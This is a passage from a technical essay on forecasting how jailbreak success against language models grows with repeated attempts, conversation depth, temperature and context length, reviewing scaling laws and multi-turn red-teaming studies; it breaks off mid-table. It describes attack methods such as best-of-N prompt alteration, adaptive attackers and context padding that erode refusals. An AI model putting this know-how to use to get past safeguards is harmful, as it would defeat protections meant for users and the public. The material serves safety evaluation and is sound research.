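The guarantee holds only on average, over new prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Coverage could be 97.5% for four-fifths of prompts and 60% for the rest and still average 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming 90% coverage for them. An attacker looking for weak spots would select prompts in a similar way.

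The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a new model, or to an updated version of the old one, without fresh calibration. It allows later responses to depend on earlier ones, so it could cover an automated attack that revises its prompt after each refusal, provided the tester calibrated with that same attack. If attackers switch to another method, the guarantee no longer applies. The bound concerns the first response that the classifier labels unsafe, and a person might disagree with that label.

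### What to record from each run

The methods need different records and answer different questions:

| Method | What the tester records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GP on the crossing time | The inputs and one crossing time per run, or the last turn reached without a crossing | A distribution for the crossing time at new inputs, for one threshold |
| Survival model | The first failure or last safe turn of each conversation, with covariates | The cumulative failure curve for a new conversation, and so its crossing time at any threshold |
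| Conformal lower bound | The first unsafe generation for each prompt, or a limit fixed in advance, plus a trained predictor | A number of generations for each new prompt that the first unsafe one should not precede, with average coverage close to a chosen level |
| Curve emulator | The inputs and the failure rate at several points in each run | A whole curve at new inputs, and a crossing time for any threshold |

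A tester who hasn't chosen a method should save the label of every reply and let some conversations continue after the first failure. The first three methods don't need those later replies, but the tester needs them to estimate the per-turn failure rate.

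## The case for deriving the curve from a law of repeated attempts

When an attacker makes independent attempts at the same request, probability theory determines much of the failure curve's shape before anyone runs a test. An emulator has to learn that shape from its runs, which is wasteful when runs are scarce. The problem is worse beyond the last measured attempt, where a GP's predictions drift back to its mean function, while a derived curve keeps following its formula.

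Take one harmful request, and suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $\theta$, whatever happened on the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-\theta)^N.$$

If $\theta$ is 1%, this chance reaches 50% at attempt 69. If $\theta$ is 0.1%, it takes 693 attempts.

A set of requests doesn't follow this formula, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that $\theta$ is 10% for half of them and 0.1% for the rest. ASR@100 is then about 55%, because nearly all the easy requests succeed within 100 attempts but only about one in ten of the hard ones does. Applying the formula to the average $\theta$, about 5%, would give nearly 100%. To predict the curve, a tester therefore needs to know how $\theta$ varies across requests.

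### Why the unbroken share falls as a power of N

Feng and colleagues assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the density near zero, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that more requests are extremely resistant.

The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises one of its exponents, so the integral has a simple form:

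$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{N+\beta-1}\,d\theta = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

$B$ is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The last step is an approximation for large $N$. Feng and colleagues calculate that it is accurate to about 1 percentage point for 20 or more attempts if $\alpha$ is below 1 and $\beta$ is below 2.

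The power law has an intuitive explanation. After $N$ attempts, most requests with $\theta$ well above $1/N$ have been broken, and most of those well below it haven't. If $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, the share of requests with $\theta$ below $1/N$ is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 60% of the remaining unbroken requests.

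A similar power law had already turned up in data. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests, altering the text at random each time. This broke 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the curves roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}.$$

When nearly every request has been broken, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the two laws give nearly the same result. They differ at lower success rates.

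Hughes and colleagues then used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000 (7,200 for images and audio). The average error was 4.6 percentage points across models and input types. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and GPT-4o's success rate rose slightly faster than a power law would give. Both would happen if the exponent grew with the number of attempts.

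### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta law into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and records the number of successes, $k$. If $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, this count follows a Beta-binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

SABER fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by maximizing the probability of the observed counts. This is better than converting each count to a rate and treating the rate as exact. If a request has $\theta = 0.2\%$, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, which would make its observed rate zero, but an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. Feng and colleagues' baseline method uses the observed rates, so it predicts that attempts on a request with an observed rate of zero will never succeed.

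The best version of SABER in most of their tests, the anchored estimator, uses the measured success rate at $n$ attempts in place of the constant in the power law:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

Only the fitted exponent $\hat\alpha$ then affects how the curve continues. The measured starting point also partly corrects for the mismatch between the real requests and a Beta distribution.

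Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two judges, giving 12 combinations. They ran 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, then forecast ASR@1000 from a sample of 100 attempts per request. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline.

The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 errors in its main results table average 1.66, which is also the figure in the abstract. No table supports 1.25, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. (The text accompanying a figure gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the baseline in what appears to be the same setting. On those numbers SABER is about five times as accurate, compared with seven times in the table.)

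The average error is low partly because some cases were easy. In half of the combinations the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, so any method that predicted close to 100% would have done well on them. The largest error was 6 points, for a combination where the true value was 89%.

A small error can matter when the threshold is high. In one case SABER predicted 96.4% and the true value was 98.7%, so its estimate of the unbroken share was almost three times the true one. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but haven't explained it.

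The Beta assumption held up fairly well. Nine combinations passed a goodness-of-fit test, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the problems to borderline results or to too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

The fitted exponents ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so testers have no universal value to use. The exponent depends on the judge as well as the model. For random text changes against Llama, $\hat\alpha$ was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other.

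The Beta law extends the curve of a tested model, but it gives no estimate for an untested one. To get one, a tester could treat $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as curve parameters and fit GPs to their logarithms, as the slope researchers did with failure time. The GPs would predict how the parameters change between models, attacks and judges, and the law would convert each prediction into a curve. Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations would be a very small ensemble for this, especially as they include only two models.

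### A law whose exponent keeps rising

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. He gives each request a barrier, which for a single attempt is

$$E = -\log\theta.$$

A success rate of 1% corresponds to a barrier of 4.6, and 0.01% to a barrier of 9.2. Biroli's model implies that barriers are approximately normally distributed across requests, so $\theta$ is approximately log-normal. Extremely resistant requests are then rarer than under any Beta distribution, so a persistent attacker breaks the remaining requests sooner.

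The local exponent measures how fast the unbroken share is falling at a given number of attempts:

$$\nu(N) = -\frac{d\log(1 - \text{ASR@}N)}{d\log N}.$$

Under the Beta law the exponent also rises at first, but it levels off at $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, it is 0.29 at 10 attempts, 0.39 at 100 and 0.40 at 1,000. Under a log-normal law it never levels off, and eventually grows roughly in proportion to $\log N$. A rising exponent at small $N$ is therefore compatible with both laws, and telling them apart requires looking for a plateau.

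Biroli measured the exponent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that it rose from 0.33 to 0.89 as the number of attempts $N$ increased from 30 to 3,000, with no plateau. The exponent grew by about 0.12 each time $N$ was multiplied by $e \approx 2.72$. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. This drift could explain why forecasts by SABER and by Hughes and colleagues tended to be too low.

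The barriers come from what physicists call a trap model, which they use to describe particles escaping from traps of random depth in glassy materials. In Biroli's version, one part of the barrier belongs to the request, and another part changes with each random alteration of the prompt. A response to alteration $a$ of request $b$ is unsafe with probability

$$p_{b,a} = \min\bigl(1,\; e^{-A_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\bigr),$$

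where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The fixed part $A_b$ follows a normal distribution across requests. The variable part $\eta_{b,a}$ follows an exponential distribution, with a rate that itself varies log-normally from request to request. This takes five numbers: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation.

One advantage of this formula is that it includes the temperature $T$. Biroli used data from one temperature to predict Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's success rates at four others. The errors were four to seven times smaller than those of a simpler formula that divides the whole barrier by $T$. An emulator would need runs at several temperatures to learn the same effect.

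### How well the trap model extrapolates

Biroli fitted the statistical model to five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it, two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and a Qwen2.5 base model, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to refuse. The same family of distributions described all five. Only the two instruction-tuned Qwen models had a separate test with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests, so the long-range evidence comes only from small Qwen2.5 models.

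For those two, Biroli fitted the law to 100 alterations of each prompt and forecast the unbroken share up to 10,000. He compared these forecasts with those from Feng and colleagues' Beta law and a fitted power law. The table gives the mean absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share. An error of 0.1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.26, and 0.3 means a factor of 2.

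| Model | Judge | Trap model | Beta law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Granite Guardian | 0.087 | 0.216 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HarmBench classifier | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Both must agree | 0.023 | 0.097 | 0.235 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Granite Guardian | 0.089 | 0.288 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench classifier | 0.031 | 0.235 | 0.208 |
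| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Both must agree | 0.022 | 0.147 | 0.145 |

The trap model was the most accurate in every row. It has five parameters to the Beta law's two, but extra parameters don't necessarily improve forecasts outside the fitted range. Biroli also fitted the trap model to half of the requests and predicted the other half. Under the HarmBench and both-agree labels, the trap model's errors were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law.

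The Beta law did well on shorter forecasts. With Granite's labels, it was as accurate as the trap model on the 3B model up to about 300 attempts, although on the 7B model the two diverged within a few hundred. Feng and colleagues' good results at 1,000 attempts are therefore compatible with Biroli's objection, which matters more as the forecast gets longer.

For the long-range fit, Biroli used all 300 responses to each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 responses per request. That is three times as many as it took to measure ASR@10,000 directly. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a tester could forecast as accurately from 100 responses, as SABER tries to do.

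The two judges disagreed widely. On the same responses from the 3B model, Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench 0.3%. When Biroli checked a sample by hand, he agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The law extrapolated well under both judges, but to very different success rates. Judge errors accumulate over many attempts, and in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) the apparent success rate of repeated sampling was either 100% or 50%, depending on the judge.

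### Does success ever become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a different departure from the power law. They add an exponential term for strong attacks:

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}.$$

Which law applies depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a $\theta$ arbitrarily close to zero, then $\mu = 0$ and the power law holds. If the attack is strong enough to have some minimum chance of success on every request, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a minimum of 1% per attempt, for example, at most about 0.004% of requests would withstand 1,000 attempts.

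Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reportedly showed this faster decline when an attack added specially constructed text to the prompt. A stronger GPT model under attack still followed an approximate power law.

Biroli suggests that the exponential decline may come from the limited number of test requests. With $P$ requests, the measured unbroken share is an average of $P$ curves of the form $(1-\theta)^N$. Once the attacker has broken nearly all of them, the hardest one dominates the average, and from then on the share declines exponentially:

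$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{(1-\theta_{\min})^N}{P}.$$

This would happen whatever the distribution of $\theta$ in a larger set of requests.

He tested the idea by repeating the calculation with random subsets of his requests. The exponential decline began later as the subsets grew, as expected if dataset size is responsible. In the 3B model's results with Granite's labels, it began at around 100 attempts even with all 400 requests. Granite contributed to this by labeling harmless responses as harmful. In Biroli's manual check of the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

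This is convincing for Biroli's data but doesn't settle the dispute. He used random alterations, while Halder and colleagues found the exponential decline with text that an algorithm had optimized to break the model. Biroli says his framework doesn't cover such attacks, and they might well give every request a minimum chance of succeeding. Repeating his subset test on Halder and colleagues' data would help settle it.

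### From 60% to 90%

The disagreement about the exponent has a large effect on crossing times. Suppose that an invented test gives ASR@100 = 60%, and the tester wants to know when the success rate will reach 90%. The unbroken share has to fall from 40% to 10%, a factor of 4. With a fixed exponent, this requires

$$\left(\frac{N}{100}\right)^{\alpha} = 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = 100 \times 4^{1/\alpha}.$$

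If $\alpha = 0.4$, then $4^{2.5} = 32$ and the crossing comes at 3,200 attempts. If $\alpha = 0.3$, it comes at about 10,000. (Feng and colleagues comment that a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow quickly and can keep the required number of attempts modest, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

Now suppose that the exponent is 0.4 at 100 attempts and rises by 0.1 for each e-fold of $N$, close to the rate Biroli measured. Write $u = \log(N/100)$ for the number of e-folds. The logarithm of the unbroken share falls by the accumulated exponent, so the crossing satisfies

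$$\int_0^u (0.4 + 0.1v)\,dv = 0.4u + 0.05u^2 = \log 4 \approx 1.386.$$

The solution is $u \approx 2.61$, which gives $N \approx 1{,}360$. A tester who assumed the exponent would stay at 0.4 would expect the crossing at more than twice this $N$.

There is also a possibility that pushes the crossing later. The Beta law implies that every request will fall eventually, but a filter might block some of them every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable:

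$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right).$$

The success rate then levels off at $1-\pi$. If $\pi$ is 5%, the breakable requests that remain unbroken have to fall from 35% of the total to 5%, a factor of 7, for the success rate to reach 90%. If $\pi$ is 10% or more, the success rate never crosses 90%.

The table shows the crossing times under all four assumptions, each starting from ASR@100 = 60%.

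| Assumption | Attempts to reach 90% | Attempts to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent fixed at 0.4 | 3,200 | 1 million |
| Exponent fixed at 0.3 | 10,000 | 22 million |
| Exponent 0.4, rising by 0.1 per e-fold | 1,360 | 24,000 |
| Exponent fixed at 0.4, with 5% of requests unbreakable | 13,000 | Never |

Even if the Beta law is exactly right, the exponent is an estimate. Feng and colleagues' variance formula implies a standard error of about 0.04 for $\alpha = 0.4$ when the tester has 159 requests and can make unlimited attempts at each. With that standard error, and ignoring any error in the 60%, the 95% interval for the 90% crossing is about 1,900 to 6,800 attempts. More attempts per request wouldn't narrow the interval, because the remaining uncertainty comes from using only 159 requests to represent all the others.

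Feng and colleagues tested a few crossing forecasts of this kind. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the furthest crossing was at only 2.4 times the number of attempts in the data. For the 90% threshold, the invented example needs a forecast at 14 to 130 times the number in its own data.

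### The most dangerous of many queries

ASR@N at large $N$ depends on the requests that take the most attempts to jailbreak. A developer about to release a model may worry more about the opposite end of the distribution, where one unusually effective prompt among the many that users send gets a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this risk.

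They estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The Gumbel-tail method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample approximately follow a Gumbel distribution. If the scores behave this way, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls in a straight line for high $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

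On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, $-\log p$ falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, which give forecasts of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The forecast crosses 1% at about 51,000 queries.

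Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of at most 1,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth. When they forecast 90,000 queries from 900, the figure was 86%.

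Some misses were much larger, since the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, probably because most queries provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

(Jones and colleagues call this baseline "log-normal", but it isn't Biroli's law. They assume that $-\log p$ is log-normal, whereas in Biroli's model it is approximately normal.)

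Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate without sampling thousands of responses. This makes large experiments practical, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

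### Attackers who learn from failure

All of these forecasts require fresh attempts from the same source. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over $N$ attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are different. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt.

Learning causes the opposite problem. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 2% chance of success. If every later attempt has the same chance, the probability of success within 20 attempts is 33%. If the attacker learns something from each refusal and the chance rises by one percentage point each time, the probability is 92%. A law fitted to attackers who didn't learn would badly underestimate this attacker's chance of success.

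A tester can check for dependence between attempts using the hazard, the share of still-unbroken requests that break at the next attempt. If attempts are independent, the hazard for a whole set of requests can only fall or stay level, because the easy requests tend to break first. This holds for any distribution of $\theta$, including Beta and log-normal. If the hazard clearly rises, the attempts can't be independent, and changing the distribution won't fix the forecast. The turns of a single conversation aren't independent attempts either.

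Biroli excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step, and Jones and colleagues tested only queries written without feedback from the model. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran include attacks that revise their prompts in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. They plot attack success against the computing power the attacker uses and fit a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They chose this curve because it is simple and did not derive it from the probabilities of individual attempts, so extending it beyond the data carries the same risk as extending the B-spline for run 1.

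## Are failure curves smooth enough, and smooth in what?

A curve emulator makes two separate assumptions about smoothness. The first is that the failure rate changes smoothly along the pressure axis, which follows from the choice of curve family. For example, a logit line in $\log t$ can't jump at turn 5. The second comes from the GP, which assumes that runs with similar input settings have similar curve parameters.

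A failure curve can be smooth from turn to turn without varying smoothly across models or settings, and vice versa. If a model's failure rate jumps from 5% to 80% at one turn, and that turn shifts gradually with temperature, a GP could still predict where the jump comes. But a GP is of little use when every model's curve climbs gently and a minor update doubles its slope.

Both assumptions were reasonable for slopes, except where the failure mechanism changed, which led the team to try B-splines. The same physical equations apply to slopes at 20° and 21°. Nobody has comparable equations for language models, so testers have to check both assumptions against data.

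### A steep start and a slow climb

The longest curves come from Salmani and Lewis, who tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B with one request for medical advice and one about building weapons. In their short experiment, they built complete conversation trees. The model gave two replies to the request, the simulated user gave two answers to each reply, and so on to depth 11, where each tree had 2¹¹ = 2,048 replies. They built ten trees for each model and request, each from a different random seed. The long conversations ran to depth 101 without branching and came from 50 seeds.

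| Model and request | Unsafe at depth 1 | Unsafe at depth 11 | Unsafe at depth 101 | Depth 1 rate implied by a logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% | 31% |

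The last column tests the simple curve from the earlier examples, $\operatorname{logit} p = a + b\log d$, where $d$ is depth. For Llama's medical request, the rates at depths 11 and 101 have logits of 0.28 and 1.27. The line through them has a slope of 0.44 and predicts a failure rate of 31% at depth 1 (a logit of −0.78), but none of the first replies in the data was unsafe. The line is also too high at depth 1 in the other five cases.

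The first-turn rates are rough because each was probably estimated from only 20 replies. Each tree has two first replies, so ten trees give 20, and the published tables for the two experiments list identical first-turn rates, all multiples of 5%. Even so, if Llama's true rate were 31%, the chance of seeing no unsafe reply in 20 would be less than 0.1%.

The line also joins points from two experimental designs. The 20,480 replies at depth 11 all descend from the same 20 first replies, so they contain less information than 20,480 independent replies would, while the replies at depth 101 come from separate conversations. Salmani and Lewis report that the experiments agree at the depths they share, so the difference in design probably doesn't explain a 31-point gap.

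A bend in the curve is a better explanation. In their account, safety starts to decline around depth 3 or 4 and then falls more gradually. A tester who ignores the bend will get crossing times wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B's medical request, a line through the rates at depths 1 and 11 reaches 70% at about depth 22, but a line through the rates at depths 11 and 101 reaches it at about depth 77.

Adding a squared term, $c(\log d)^2$, lets the curve bend, but it can create a worse problem by making the predicted failure rate fall at large depths. If the tester replaces Llama's 0 out of 20 with a rate of about 2.4% (the usual correction for an empirical logit), the curve passes through all three medical rates exactly. It then peaks at depth 77 and falls to 39% by depth 1,000, although nothing in the data suggests that the model would become safer. A line with one bend would be more sensible, but the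 tester would have to estimate and emulate the bend's location and the slope on each side.

Depth is also an imperfect measure of pressure. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, and after depths 30 to 40 the share stayed around half or more for much of the conversation. Yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions remain in the context and make further concessions more likely. They also caution that a message labelled safe may still advance the harmful goal indirectly.

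### Where the bend comes depends on the test

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, found a different pattern when they tested 19 models on 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, with another model scoring each reply from 1 to 10 for safety. For attacks in which the user argues from false premises, the scores fluctuated over the first three turns and dropped markedly after turn 4. They show this pattern only for that type of attack.

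The late drop may come partly from how the dialogues were built. Human annotators steered each conversation step by step and stopped when it was long enough, when the attack had clearly worked, or when the model had firmly refused. The dialogues that reached turn 8 are a selected group, so they may differ from those that ended at turn 4. The tested models also answered within prewritten conversations, whose earlier replies came from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. Even if a tested model would have refused at turn 2, its context at turn 3 might already contain a concession from one of those models.

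A small drop in an average score can also mean a large rise in the failure rate. Cao and colleagues count a score below 7 as a successful attack. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a drop in the average from 8.5 to 7.5 would raise the failure rate from 7% to 31%.

In other tests, most of the decline in safety comes much earlier. Of the 1,789 medical conversations in Jamil and Schmitt's study that began with a safe reply and later turned unsafe, 87% did so at the second turn. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, reports median safety scores of about 9.5, 6.5 and 5.5 over three turns. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text, in dialogues of up to eight turns. For ten of the models, attack success rose most between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue.

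Early success is also common when an automated attacker revises its prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used an attack that searched for a working prompt in up to three steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. The two later steps therefore averaged about half as many successes each as the first. Only this pattern is useful here, because a panel of judge models confirmed 393 and 685 successes for the same attack, so the step counts come from a different tally.

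These findings conflict less than they seem to. Franco's counts add up to a cumulative curve, which tends to flatten because the requests that most easily cause failures do so first, whereas the per-turn rate doesn't have this tendency.

A failure rate can be smooth only as an average over many conversations, because each conversation is either safe or unsafe at a given turn. If conversations become unsafe at different turns, the average rises gradually even though each one changes abruptly. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user improvised, which would spread out those turns. Jamil and Schmitt's fixed script applied the same pressure at the same turn, so many conversations changed together.

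A single curve family is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of test. It is safest to build the ensemble from runs of one test procedure, and to choose the family after looking at a few complete curves that procedure produces. A pilot with 20 conversations would be enough to show a jump from 5% to 60%.

### What takes the place of height and angle?

The slope emulators had five inputs, each of which could vary continuously within a range. A language-model evaluation has a few inputs like this, but several important ones are not continuous.

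**Temperature** is the easiest to vary. In Larsen's tests, randomness in the labels mostly rose gradually with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds was 5% at temperature 0, 13% at 0.3, 17% at 0.7 and 24% at 1.0. But the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3%. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures may produce replies too incoherent to be harmful.

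Temperature can also change the shape of a curve while barely changing its starting point. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes tests on Llama 2 models in which temperature usually had little effect on the success rate of a single attempt. But at higher temperatures, success rates varied more across prompts, and fewer were indistinguishable from zero, so repeated attempts should work better.

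Results for plain harmful requests in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) fit this. With ten samples per request, Gemma 3 1B's attack success rate was 19% at temperature 0.7 and 16% at 1.0. With 1,000 samples, it was 45% at 0.7 and 51% at 1.0. An emulator in which temperature shifts only the level of the curve can't reproduce this reversal, so the tester should let temperature affect the slope too. It also makes sense to leave temperature 0 out of the ensemble, since repeated attempts there give nearly identical answers and the curve hardly rises.

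**Context length** is continuous too, but its effects are less regular. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text, or 800,000 for one model. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, then fell somewhat by 800,000. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and became less likely to refuse. (The abstract puts its rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, while the results section has it falling by half, to about 40%.)

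A GP might fit gradual changes like these if the tester put context length on a log scale. Grok's ability to complete tasks would be harder to fit because it collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A failure rate that counts completed harmful tasks would drop in that range because the model could no longer finish them, for reasons unrelated to refusal. The type and position of the padding also affected the results, so a tester would have to hold both constant.

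**The amount of safety training** comes closest to the original purpose of an emulator, because every new value requires training another model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) trained a small Brazilian-Portuguese model six times, raising the share of general-purpose examples in the safety training data from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 points. Refusals of harmless requests fell as the share rose, with a bend in the curve. A GP can learn this kind of curve from a handful of runs, although this one measures excessive caution, not harmful answers.

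*No Safe Dose* (2026) gives an example of a smooth curve for harmful output, but for image generators. As the share of unsafe images in the training data rose from 0% to 1%, 5% and 10%, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

For language models, more safety data doesn't reliably reduce failures. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that a quarter to a half of the available jailbreak examples usually worked about as well as all of them. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers mixed safety examples into training on maths problems. A few examples from one dataset sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Safety got worse as the share of examples from another dataset increased. The tester would need to treat the data source as a separate, categorical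 input.

### Jumps and hidden differences in training

Some evidence suggests that failure rates could jump during training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on work by Peng and colleagues, who described a "safety basin" around a safe model's parameters. Changing the parameters within this region leaves the model's behaviour mostly safe, but safety collapses almost at once beyond the edge. If fine-tuning moves a model past that edge, a little more training could cause a large increase in failures.

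*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is a reason to be careful about such claims. It examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. The researchers found no reproducible transition inside the models that predicted when the wider misbehaviour would start, and the results depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data.

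That sensitivity is a problem for an emulator even if there are no jumps. Suppose two training runs both use 30% safety data, but their examples are formatted differently and the failure rates are 10% and 20%. An emulator whose only input is the percentage of safety data can only treat the difference as noise. Testing each model on more conversations won't reduce this noise, because it comes from differences between the trained models and not from variation in their replies. The tester would have to train several models at the same setting to measure it, and without that check could easily mistake noise for a jump.

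### Why a new model is not a nearby point

Model identity has no scale, so there is no point halfway between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A tester could describe models by size or release date, but neither reliably predicts safety. Cao and colleagues compared two sizes of Baichuan2 and found that the larger did better on privacy and fairness, while the smaller did better on morality and aggression.

Franco's results show the difficulty of using release date as a GP input. Across two attack methods tested on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the later Fable 5, and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. For one-shot persuasion, it rose from 0.42% to 7.63% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Such a GP would have treated the two Fable models as close neighbours. Shifting the whole curve up wouldn't have fixed the prediction either, because success on child-safety requests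 under the search attack fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

Part of the change may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the overall change more reliable than its size. If the newer attacker accounts for some of the difference, the choice of attacker is another input the tester would need to control.

A more promising way to describe a model is by its behaviour in a short, cheap test. Across the eight models in Jamil and Schmitt's study, the first-turn failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the share of initially safe conversations that later became unsafe. There were large exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn, with failure rates of 25.8% and 33.8%, but then 96.2% of its initially safe conversations turned unsafe, compared with 70.9%. A short test would help to predict a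 new model's curve, but the emulator would need wide intervals. (Testers can also learn a prior from earlier models, which the next section discusses.)

### One input space that could work and one that would fail

A feasible emulator would stay with one open-weight model, whose parameters don't change unless the tester changes them. The table gives a possible design.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
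| Temperature | Varied from 0.3 to 1.0 |
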